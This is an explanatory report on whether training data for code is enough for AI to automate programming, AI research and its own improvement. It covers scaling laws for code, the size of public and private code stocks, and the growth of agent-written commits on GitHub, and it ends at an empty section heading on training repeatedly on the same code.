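# Whether There Is Enough Data for AI to Automate Programming and Improve Itself

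## The claim that AI lacks the data to automate programming

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to program from billions of lines of code that people have written and from practice tasks that a computer can mark. If this data doesn't teach a skill, a model may never learn it. Some forecasters conclude that AI cannot take over all of software development, or improve itself without people, because the data for the missing skills does not exist and would take too long to make. Others think that companies can make the data, or that better learning methods will need less of it.

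The dispute matters outside the software industry because AI systems are software. An AI that could do the work of the engineers who build models and the researchers who decide what to try next could help build a better AI, which could then do the same. A lasting shortage of data would slow this process or prevent it from starting.

### What programmers do

Writing code is only one stage of making software. Suppose a clinic wants its patients to book appointments online. Someone first has to find out what the clinic wants, including details such as whether a patient can cancel an hour before an appointment and who may see the reason for a visit. The clinic itself may not know these details. Someone then designs the system, deciding how to store the records and how the parts fit together. Programmers write the code and test it by running it on cases where they already know the right answer.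 A colleague reviews the code before it joins the rest. The team then deploys the program (puts it on the machines that patients will use) and maintains it for years, fixing faults and adapting it as the clinic changes. The stages overlap, and a fault found after deployment can require changes to the design.

The same work also varies in how much a person has to decide. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how this increases with seniority. A new employee gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

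### Four milestones

"Automating programming" can mean several things, and forecasts depend heavily on which meaning is used. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

The least demanding milestone is that AI writes most of the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he said that this had come true at Anthropic and some other places, and called it "a very weak criterion". By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The criterion is weak because programmers have automated code-writing before.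 *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) points out that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip, produce nearly all machine code but did not put programmers out of work.

Doing all software engineering, from the clinic's first vague request to the repairs years later, is a much larger step for AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), includes a milestone close to this called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a project to build advanced AI. Erdil and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. They suspect that an AI able to meet it could do nearly anything a person does at a computer, so software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate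 but among the last it automates fully.

AI research takes judgement as well as a good deal of software engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work between research engineers, who code experiments, fix bugs and gather datasets, and research scientists, who think of hypotheses, choose among experiments and decide how to use computing power. To do all AI research, AI would need both the engineers' skills and the scientists' judgement, which forecasters call "research taste". Cotra would count AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached even a far lower bar, at which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could make some progress without any people instead of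 getting stuck within weeks.

The last case is AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic defines this "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not there yet", chiefly because people still choose the goals. If the improvement accelerated without needing more hardware, forecasters would call it a software intelligence explosion. Self-improvement is harder to supply with data than a single round of automated research. An AI could match today's researchers by learning from what people have written about today's methods, and then have little to learn from once it had invented new ones.

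A shortage of data could block one of these milestones but not another, and they could arrive in different orders. An AI company can record its own research far more easily than the work of a hospital or a bank. Toner and colleagues therefore think it conceivable that a company could fully automate AI research and still lack the data to make its systems useful in other fields.

### How a language model learns

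A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". Code breaks into tokens the same way. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine those probabilities.

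Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers have the model predict each next token in a very large amount of text and code, and where it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. No one has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text. This is why ordinary code on the internet is useful for training, even though people wrote it for other purposes.

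Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. The software setting where the model works is called an environment, and the test, program or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded is called a verifier. In a 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain describe a typical programming case. The environment is a repository (a project's stored code and its history) at a point when some of its tests fail. The model edits the code, and the verifier reruns the tests. This kind of verifier is cheap to run and fairly objective, but it doesn't measure everything engineers care about. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some are better designed than others.

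Even a model that learns through practice needs human examples, because if it fails every attempt, it can't learn what to do differently. Erdil and colleagues therefore expect developers to start with data from professionals at work before using reinforcement learning.

How much data this takes depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People need far less than language models, which pretrain on trillions of tokens. Amodei, who remarked to Patel that humans don't see trillions of words, called the gap a genuine puzzle but guessed that it might not matter. On this view, pretraining does part of what evolution did for the human brain, and a finished model can adapt quickly to new material it is given. If models became as sample-efficient as people, most of the worry about data would disappear, because a person can learn to be an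 engineer from the code and colleagues they encounter in a few years.

### Three kinds of shortage

"Not enough data" can describe three different situations, which Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation, keeps apart:

- Quantity: there is too little data of a kind that developers already have. A lab with ten thousand bug-fixing tasks that needs a million more of the same difficulty is short of quantity.
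- Quality: the data shows the right skill at too low a level. Programs by students may run correctly and still teach a model to write code that fails once a million people use it. Better programmers, or harder practice tasks, would supply what is missing.
- Coverage: nothing in the data shows the skill at all. A lab might hold millions of finished programs and not one record of an engineer working out, from a customer's muddled complaint, what to build.

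Fixing one of these may not fix the others. Another billion lines of finished code will not teach a model how to question a customer. Forethought considers coding data abundant and data that demonstrates research taste much scarcer, so a high estimate of the world's code is encouraging for automating programming but is little evidence about automating AI research.

### Two versions of the worry

In July 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published "chinchilla's wild implications", an essay on a study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They had fitted a formula for how a model's errors fall as its parameters and training tokens increase. Nostalgebraist used the formula to argue that data had become a tighter constraint on language models than their size, and that code was an especially bad case because the entire supply was tiny compared with the gains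 from having more. Epoch AI took up this worry about quantity the same year and projected that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text around 2024.

Neither forecast is reliable now. Epoch AI later tried to replicate the formula and judged that the fitted values nostalgebraist had relied on were poor. The 2022 projection assumed no major gains in data efficiency, an assumption the paper itself called unrealistic. Forethought judges that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet data, but that the overall pace kept up because developers found new techniques such as reinforcement learning.

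Erdil and colleagues wrote in May 2025, when that shift was under way, and they worry mostly about the data's quality and coverage. They argue that trying to automate software engineering with the data available in 2025 was like trying to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on all the text that existed in 1980. Even with enough computing power, there would be far too little data. They compare the practice environments of the time to a job in which a trainee engineer has no internet access, lacks standard tools and can never work with more than two people at once. They also consider verifiers too limited. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it is far harder to score whether an AI understood a customer with no clear specification in mind, or whether its code will still be easy to change in a few years.

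From this comparison they conclude that the shortage is "a data problem, not an algorithms problem", and that people can build the data. The three founded Mechanize, which makes environments for the leading AI labs and counts Patel among its investors. The company does best if labs believe both that good practice tasks are scarce and that money will buy them, so the claim that people can build the data is worth checking against other evidence. The claim that the data is missing has support from Forethought, which has no environments to sell and also thinks that automating AI research may require building data for most parts of the work. The speed at which the web grew after 1980 is a poor guide to how fast this gap can close, because people filled the web for their own reasons, at no cost to AI developers, while nobody is going to produce graded exercises in software design as a by-product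 of something else.

### The argument in steps

Behind both versions lies an argument with four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Today's methods give a model the skills that its data teaches. The way to check this is to test models on work unlike their training, and informed people read the results differently. Erdil and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tended to produce models that did well on the narrow tasks they had practised and poorly elsewhere. Amodei, talking to Patel, recalled that early language models had the same fault until developers trained them on a broad sweep of the internet. One of these could then continue a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen. Amodei expects varied practice tasks to have the same effect. The further skills carry over, the fewer of them need data of their own.

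2. The full range of software work needs data of particular kinds, including data on finding out what customers want, on design and on years of maintenance. Studies of how engineers spend their time bear on this, as do comparisons of that work with what repositories record. So do the failures of AI agents, if they cluster where the records are thin.

3. The amount needed far exceeds what exists. This is a matter of measurement: how quickly models improve with more data, how much code there is, and how many good practice tasks. Any such estimate holds only for learners of a given sample efficiency, and a better training method can make it obsolete.

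4. Nothing else can fill the gap in time. The candidates are code and tasks that models generate, environments that companies build, recordings of engineers at work, and learning methods that need less data. Training experiments show whether a substitute works at all, and costs and production rates show how soon there could be enough of it. Erdil and colleagues accept most of the argument up to this point and part with it here. Forethought has a further objection where AI research is concerned: the companies trying to automate that research are also the places where it happens, so they can watch their systems fail and make data to suit.

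5. Full automation is therefore distant, or blocked altogether. "Distant" is much the easier claim to defend. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved a median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the group's model left out possible data bottlenecks, and guessed that including them would lengthen the timeline "a bit". "Blocked" requires a shortage that neither money nor better algorithms could ever relieve. The record of what AI has already automated tests the conclusion directly, though perhaps not decisively. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people who expected slow progress could answer each new success by saying that the tasks AI had taken over were the ones that are unusually easy to specify and check.

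## How much code a language model needs

Whether there is enough code depends partly on how much a model can use. Researchers estimate this with scaling laws, formulas they fit to many small training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. The best-known scaling law describes ordinary text. Code seems to follow a different one, and two large studies of code disagree about what it is.

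### A scaling law, term by term

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a lower probability means a higher loss. Researchers average this over a large sample. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 78% would have a loss of about 0.25.

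Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results.

E is the loss that would remain if both the model and its training data were infinitely large. Some of this loss is unavoidable because, for example, a programmer could have named a variable "total" or "sum" with nothing earlier in the file to indicate which. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Both shrink with diminishing returns as N and D grow, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly. Halving B/D^b takes four times as much data if b is 0.5, and about ten times as much if b is 0.3.

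Developers have to trade the two penalties against each other because computing power costs money. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much again. Training therefore costs about 6ND operations. On a fixed budget C, doubling the size of the model halves the number of tokens it can train on. To find the best split, put D = C/(6N) into the formula and look for the N that gives the lowest loss. It lies where

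aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At that point a 1% larger model would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more data would, so there is nothing to gain by moving budget from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives a best model size proportional to C^(b/(a+b)) and a best dataset size proportional to C^(a/(a+b)). As *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes, the two grow at the same rate only if a and b are equal. A small exponent on data means that more and more of the budget has to go into data, because the data penalty shrinks slowly.

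Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers had been using most of their extra computing power to make models larger. DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The group used the same amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

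The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the formula. The group estimated the best split in three ways. For a model with a trillion parameters, their training curves gave 21 trillion tokens, while the fitted formula gave 94 trillion. Epoch AI later judged the formula's fitted values to be poor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) redid the fit with newer code and three ways of counting parameters, and got about 20 each time.

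But 20 tokens per parameter is only the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, since it will be cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of LLaMA-3 8B, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### The same experiment on code

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on nothing but code. The models had between 0.2 and 3.8 billion parameters and saw between 2 and 128 billion tokens, drawn from public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers measured loss on a private codebase that experienced engineers had written for real use, which made it unlikely that the models had met any of it in training. Their fit was:

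L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

The exponent on data is much smaller than the exponent on model size. Halving the size penalty takes about four times as many parameters, but halving the data penalty takes about ten times as many tokens. The best number of tokens per parameter therefore rises by a factor of about 1.7 for every tenfold increase in computing power.

Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula called Farseer, in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. It matched the 117 runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. They then tested both formulas on three larger runs, each using 5.36 × 10²¹ operations.

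| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss predicted by simpler formula | Loss predicted by Farseer | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2657 | 0.2593 | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2623 | 0.2535 | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2629 | 0.2558 | 0.2585 |

The run at 150 tokens per parameter did best, as Farseer predicted. The simpler formula puts the best ratio at this budget nearer 200. But both formulas predicted that 424 tokens per parameter would beat 20, and it did worse. They seem to underestimate the harm done by making a model too small for its data, which is a reason for caution about using either to argue for very high ratios. The differences are also small. Moving from 20 to 150 tokens per parameter is like raising the probability given to the correct token from 77.3% to 77.6%.

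Code needs more data than text even though it is easier to predict, and Luo and colleagues think the two facts have the same cause. Code has a limited set of rules and many standard patterns, which a model learns early in training. After that, most new files repeat those patterns, so the model has to be trained on a huge number of files to encounter a new kind of program. A larger model helps, on this account, because it can better learn how simple pieces combine into complicated algorithms. The explanation is plausible but untested, since none of the training runs compared repetitive code with varied code. If it is right, the shortage is partly one of quality, and Luo and colleagues suggest that giving models more examples of complex code would work better than adding more ordinary code.

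They also tested whether ordinary text could replace some of the missing code. They repeated all 117 runs twice, once with 70% code and 30% text and once with the proportions reversed. They counted only the code tokens when comparing results, so each model trained on a mixture got as much code as its code-only counterpart, plus the text. Even with this advantage, the mixtures did worse than pure code at every ratio for a model of 0.94 billion parameters. Text helped only when both the model and the supply of code were small. The clearest benefit was at 31.6 million parameters, where the mixture with 70% code stayed ahead until almost 300 code tokens per parameter. This result is extrapolated from the fitted curve, because the smallest model they trained was more than six times that size.

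### Different languages, and a disagreement

Luo and colleagues treated all code as one kind of data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied seven programming languages in a separate paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code*. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and datasets of up to a trillion tokens. The study centred on 420 models, each trained on a single language.

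Of the languages tested, Python, which lets programmers write the same thing in many ways, gained the most from larger models and more data, while Rust, which has strict rules, gained much less. Python also had the highest floor, the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and C# had the lowest. A dataset heavy in Python will therefore give a different scaling law from one heavy in Rust, so there may be no single answer to how much code a model needs.

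Yang and colleagues trained models either twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one programming language, or once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another language. Six of the seven languages did better when mixed with another, while Python did slightly worse with every partner except Java. Adding C#, which resembles Java, cut the loss on Java by about 20%, but gains for the other languages were mostly below 6%. Because the comparison was with repeating the same code, the experiment doesn't show that C# is as good as new Java code for learning Java, but it does suggest that a developer who is short of code in one language can partly make up for it with another.

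Yang and colleagues conclude that, in every language, adding data improves a model more than adding parameters. Luo and colleagues expected increases in model size to stop helping sooner on code than on text, but found that they helped more on code. These two findings are compatible, because the first compares data with size and the second compares code with text, but the fitted exponents conflict. In the formula that Yang and colleagues fitted to their best mixture of languages, the exponent is 0.686 for data and 0.219 for size, while Luo and colleagues report 0.298 for data and 0.485 for size.

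The two sets of exponents give very different forecasts. With ten times the computing power, Luo and colleagues' formula calls for 4.2 times the data and a model 2.4 times as large, while Yang and colleagues' exponents call for only 1.7 times the data and a model 5.7 times as large. When extra data is very effective, the error due to limited data soon becomes negligible, and the budget is better spent on a larger model. Running out of data is therefore less of a concern if data helps more.

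Hoffmann's group also applied their method to GitHub code in 2022, and their result lies between the other two. They found that ten times the computing power calls for 3.0 times the data and a model 3.4 times as large. Of the three groups, only Luo and colleagues found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with computing power. How they counted parameters probably doesn't explain this. They left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the numbers that a model works with, and Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis implies that leaving out such parameters would make the ratio rise more slowly or fall. Differences in what the groups measured may explain more. Yang and colleagues derived their exponents from loss on writing programs and translating them from one language to another, after training that included many versions of the same algorithms. Luo and colleagues used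 ordinary production code and tested their formula on larger runs, so theirs is the better guide to learning from repositories. But how the ratio changes with computing power is still an open question.

The finding that code needs a high ratio of tokens to parameters at a modest budget is better supported. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, trained more than 500 models on English web text. It found a best ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, which barely changed across filtering methods or across budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. The three large runs on code had budgets within that range. At a similar budget, the best ratio was therefore about 11 for web text and somewhere near 150 for code.

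### What the formula implies for large budgets

Luo and colleagues' simpler formula can be used to estimate the best code-only dataset size for a much larger budget. With their constants, the best model size for a budget of C operations is about 22.4 × (C/6)^0.381. At 10²⁴ operations, this is 15.5 billion parameters, and dividing C/6 by that number gives 10.8 trillion tokens. The last two columns of the table show how much data the same budget would need if the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed at 150, the best of the three large runs, or at the 20 that Hoffmann's group found for text.

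| Training operations | Best model size | Best code dataset | Tokens per parameter | Dataset at a constant 150 | Dataset at a constant 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 15.5 billion | 10.8 trillion | 690 | 5.0 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 1,200 | 16 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 89 billion | 186 trillion | 2,100 | 50 trillion | 18 trillion |

The bottom row extrapolates far beyond the data. A budget of 10²⁶ operations is almost 19,000 times that of the three large runs, and 186 trillion tokens is about 200 times all the code that Luo and colleagues had available. The rise from 150 or 200 tokens per parameter to 2,100 comes entirely from the gap between two exponents, which they estimated from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. If the ratio stayed at 150, the model would need 50 trillion tokens. The need could also exceed 186 trillion,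 because the ratio rises even faster under Farseer. The simpler formula has a floor of 0.22 and Farseer's is practically zero, although both fit the same 117 runs to within about 1%. Better training methods could lower all of these figures.

A developer can train a model with less code than the ideal amount, but doing so wastes computing power. Suppose a developer with enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations had only 18 trillion tokens of code, a tenth of the ideal amount, and made the model ten times as large to compensate. By the same formula, the loss would be 0.2286 instead of 0.2261. With enough code, the developer could have reached a loss of 0.2286 using about a fifth of the computing power, so the shortage would waste around four-fifths of a very expensive training run. The model would still be better than any the developer could have trained on the same code with less computing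 power.

### Predicting code and doing software work

All these figures are about predicting the next token of finished code, and a model can get better at this without getting much better at software work. Loss weights every token equally. In a clinic's booking program, a closing bracket counts as much as the word that determines who may see the reason for a patient's visit, so a model can lower its loss by predicting brackets better, which doesn't help the clinic.

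Loss doesn't reliably predict performance even on exam-style tests. The Apple researchers point out that it can't be used to tell which of two datasets is better, because text that is easy to predict produces a low loss regardless of how much a model learns from it. They had to measure accuracy separately, and found that its relationship to loss depended on both the dataset and the test.

The arrangement of training data can affect a model's performance in ways that a formula based only on N and D cannot predict. Yang and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, mostly code. For one model they shuffled the programs, and for the other they placed each program next to its translation in another language. On a standard set of programming exercises, the pairing raised the share of Java problems solved from 15% to 32% but lowered the share of Python problems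 solved from 34% to 26%.

These exercises are a small part of the job. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not reflect harder work such as repairing programs or making changes across several files. A scaling law fitted to repositories describes only how quickly a model learns what the repositories contain, so it cannot measure how much of the job they leave out.

The table also overstates demand by assuming a model trained on code alone. A useful programming model also has to understand requests, bug reports and manuals, which people write in ordinary language. Code made up only 4% of Chinchilla's training data. In one of the Apple experiments, selecting web pages that resembled GitHub lowered the average score on ten general tests to 52.3%, from 56.0% with no selection. Luo and colleagues found that text hinders larger models, but they tested only how well the models predict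 code, not the other abilities that text improves. Neither study of code shows what the mixture of code and text should be. Luo and colleagues tried only two mixtures, and Yang and colleagues compared ways to divide a training budget among programming languages but kept ordinary text at one-eighth of the total.

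## How much code exists and how far it can be reused

By the estimates above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need between 18 trillion and 186 trillion tokens of code. The largest open collection of code holds about 4.9 trillion. Developers could narrow that gap by using private code, using code that AI writes, or training on the same code several times.

### The public stock

Nostalgebraist guessed in 2022 that there were about 1 trillion tokens of code to train on. The best measurements since then come from The Stack, a series of free datasets of public code from GitHub. BigCode, a collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built the first two versions. Hugging Face built the third, which came out in 2026. The table draws on the documentation for *The Stack v2* and *The Stack v3*. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, and a byte of code is usually one character.

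| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the newest code | 2022 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| Whole collection | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | 550 to 900 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |

The training set grew almost 25-fold in three years, mostly because its builders changed what they collected and kept.

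The first big change was to the licence rule. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) accepted only code with a permissive licence, which lets anyone reuse the code with few conditions. This rule removed most of what the team had collected. According to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*, the team downloaded 92 TB from 137 million repositories, and 28 TB remained after they selected file types. The first release contained 3.1 TB in 30 programming languages. (The 6.4 TB in the table is from a later release that covered 358 languages.) For version 2, BigCode also kept files for which it could find no licence. Only about a tenth of code has a permissive licence, by BigCode's figures, so including the unlicensed files could account for most of the tenfold growth between the first two collections.

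Between versions 2 and 3, the whole collection grew 1.7-fold, while the training set grew about eightfold in bytes. If Hugging Face had kept the same share of its collection for version 3 as BigCode did for version 2, version 3 would have about 930 billion training tokens instead of 4.9 trillion.

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams removed near-duplicates. For version 3, Hugging Face searched for pairs of files whose short runs of tokens overlapped by at least 70%, linked these pairs into clusters, and kept one file from each cluster for the training set. If file A resembles B and B resembles C, linking puts all three in one cluster even when A and C have little in common, so Hugging Face added a check for such false matches. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the team also found a bug that had made version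 2 discard more files than BigCode intended. Removing near-duplicates left 48% of the version 2 collection and 87% of version 3. Some of the apparent growth is therefore code that was already on GitHub in 2023.

The quality filters passed 6% of the remaining code in version 2 and 16% in version 3, which is harder to explain because Hugging Face describes the filters as nearly the same in both versions. BigCode puts the version 2 training set at about 900 billion tokens, while Hugging Face puts it at about 550 billion, and neither explains the difference.

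If the version 2 collection had yielded training tokens at the same rate as version 3, its 67.5 TB would have given about 2.9 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the public stock of code grew by about 2 trillion tokens in two years, or roughly 30% a year, and nostalgebraist's guess was too low by a factor of about three.

Even that growth rate reflects better collection as well as new code. BigCode's crawl in 2022 reached 137 million repositories, but a year later version 2, which drew on the Software Heritage archive, covered only 104 million. Hugging Face went back to crawling GitHub directly and reached 224 million, so some of the repositories that appear new must be old ones that the archive had missed. Other changes reduced the measured growth. Version 3 leaves out files larger than 5 megabytes, where version 2 allowed 10, and it skips forks (copies of other people's repositories) with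 fewer than five stars from users.

There is also more public code than these 4.9 trillion tokens. The 99.3 TB that remained before quality filtering would come to about 31 trillion tokens, at the training set's average of 3.2 bytes per token. Much of this would be of little use for training. The filters remove machine-generated files, large blocks of encoded data and web pages with hardly any visible text. But they also cap the total amount of JavaScript, one of the most widely used languages, so they presumably discard some ordinary code too. The licence rule also excludes code under licences such as the GPL, which covers the Linux kernel.

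A company could choose to be less cautious about licences. Hugging Face itself keeps unlicensed files, although a missing licence gives the public no right to reuse the code. Programmers have challenged this kind of use in court with little success so far. A group of them lost a copyright case against GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, in a US appeals court in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

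### Private code

Companies keep most of their code private, and nobody has measured how much there is. The blog Educating Silicon estimated in 2024 that private code came to about 20 trillion tokens. It took published guesses that people have written 1 trillion to 3 trillion lines of code and multiplied by about 10 tokens per line, which gives 10 trillion to 30 trillion tokens. It then compared the result with the 0.78 trillion tokens known to be public at the time and judged a total about 20 times as large to be reasonable.

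That check no longer works, because version 3 of The Stack raised the figure for public code to 4.9 trillion tokens. The line counts are guesses, and they cover all code ever written, much of which has probably disappeared. A second, equally rough estimate gives a similar figure. heise online's *GitHub*, an article on the platform's 2025 statistics, puts private repositories at about 82% of GitHub's source code. If the other 18% corresponds to 4.9 trillion tokens, the private part comes to about 22 trillion. But the percentage may describe activity on the site instead of stored code, and the 4.9 trillion is what remains after heavy filtering. These estimates suggest only that there is probably several times as much private code as public code.

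AI developers can't simply take private code. In *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected non-public text such as instant messages to stay out of large-scale training because using it raises legal problems and because it sits on separate platforms whose owners compete with one another. Both reasons apply to code, perhaps more strongly. A bank's software may reveal how the bank sets prices or where its security is weak, and an AI developer would have to make a separate deal with every bank. The exception is the code that AI companies write themselves, which is a tiny part of the total but the most relevant part for automating AI research.

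### Code as a share of all text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough to train on, and it assumes that training on the same text several times multiplies the effective stock by two to five. Without that multiplier, the estimate is 60 to 150 trillion tokens, and 4.9 trillion tokens of code would equal 3% to 8% of it.

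That makes code look scarcer than it is, because the builders of The Stack removed near-duplicates much more strictly than people who collect web text often do. FineWeb, a popular collection of English web pages, has 15 trillion tokens, but only 3 to 4 trillion would survive full removal of duplicates, according to Educating Silicon. By that measure, The Stack has at least as many distinct tokens of code as FineWeb has of English.

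Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would start using the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The date depended on how developers trained their models. If they used the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget, the stock would last until a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. Training smaller models on more data would use up the stock sooner, by 2027 at five times that ratio and by 2025 at a hundred times.

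The fastest of these scenarios does not seem to have happened. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, still far below 300 trillion. If training sets kept growing at that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2027, in the earlier part of the forecast range. But two models from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and the leading American developers generally don't publish the size of their training sets. The range runs for another six years, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

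Reaching the limit may also matter less for programming than for other fields. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that synthetic data, which models generate, had reliably improved models only in relatively narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. They expected developers to respond to a shortage by investing in synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that need less data. The turn to reinforcement learning in 2025 fits that expectation.

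### Code that AI writes

Agents now write a large share of new code, but one widely repeated measure of the increase is misleading. In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, posted that the platform had 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in 2026. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) took its headline from this comparison.

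GitHub has since published a very different baseline. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the year from October to September. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, gives 34.3 billion commits for the latest year and 12.9 billion for the year before, a 2.7-fold rise. The pace that Daigle described is only about 11% above 12.9 billion. heise online had reported the same figure of 1 billion from GitHub's previous annual report, so it was not a mistake. GitHub probably counted commits more narrowly then. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) mentions that GitHub recalculated another measure, the number of times developers uploaded code, to compare years on the same definition.

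The largest increase in commits came after Daigle's post. In late April GitHub's chief technology officer published a chart showing a peak of 1.4 billion commits a month. Campbell (2026) reported further growth in August, in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, and EconoTimes puts the September total at 7.38 billion, more than five times that of September 2025. GitHub noticed activity picking up around June and attributed it to better models, better tools for agents and more work running in the cloud.

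Agents account for much of this. Programmers and agents usually propose changes to a project by submitting a pull request, which others review. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40%, or 110 million, in September. Rojas adds that GitHub treats the percentage as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects.

None of these figures measures how much usable code AI is adding to the public stock. An agent may save its work after every small step, which adds commits without adding much code. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits grew sixfold in a year, while merged (accepted) pull requests grew fourfold. Most of the totals also include private repositories. Contributions to public open-source projects slightly more than doubled, to 2.5 billion, so the public stock is probably growing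 more slowly than the totals.

AI-written code counts as new data to the extent that it contains something a model could not already have predicted. If an agent writes a standard login page for a clinic's booking site, and a similar model would have given nearly every token a high probability, training that model on the page will hardly change it. Other code contains information from outside the model. The clinic may have asked for an unusual cancellation rule, a test may have exposed a mistake, or a reviewer may have rejected two earlier versions. A later model can learn from a finished program that reflects this information, even if an agent wrote every line.

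Accepted code is likely to be more useful for training than agents' raw output, because a person or a test has selected it. But acceptance is a weak filter if reviewers are too busy to look closely. Agents' pull requests are more likely than others to change several files (87% compared with 79%), so they can take longer to check. Repeated training on model output can also degrade a model. Developers who want to avoid AI-written code will find it increasingly difficult, because many repositories don't record which assistants their programmers used.

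Version 3 of The Stack stops in August 2025, four months before GitHub saw agents' work accelerate sharply. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, it already contains substantial amounts of AI-written code, but a version 4 would contain far more. The next measured increase in the stock of public code may therefore be the largest yet and the hardest to interpret.

### Training on the same code again

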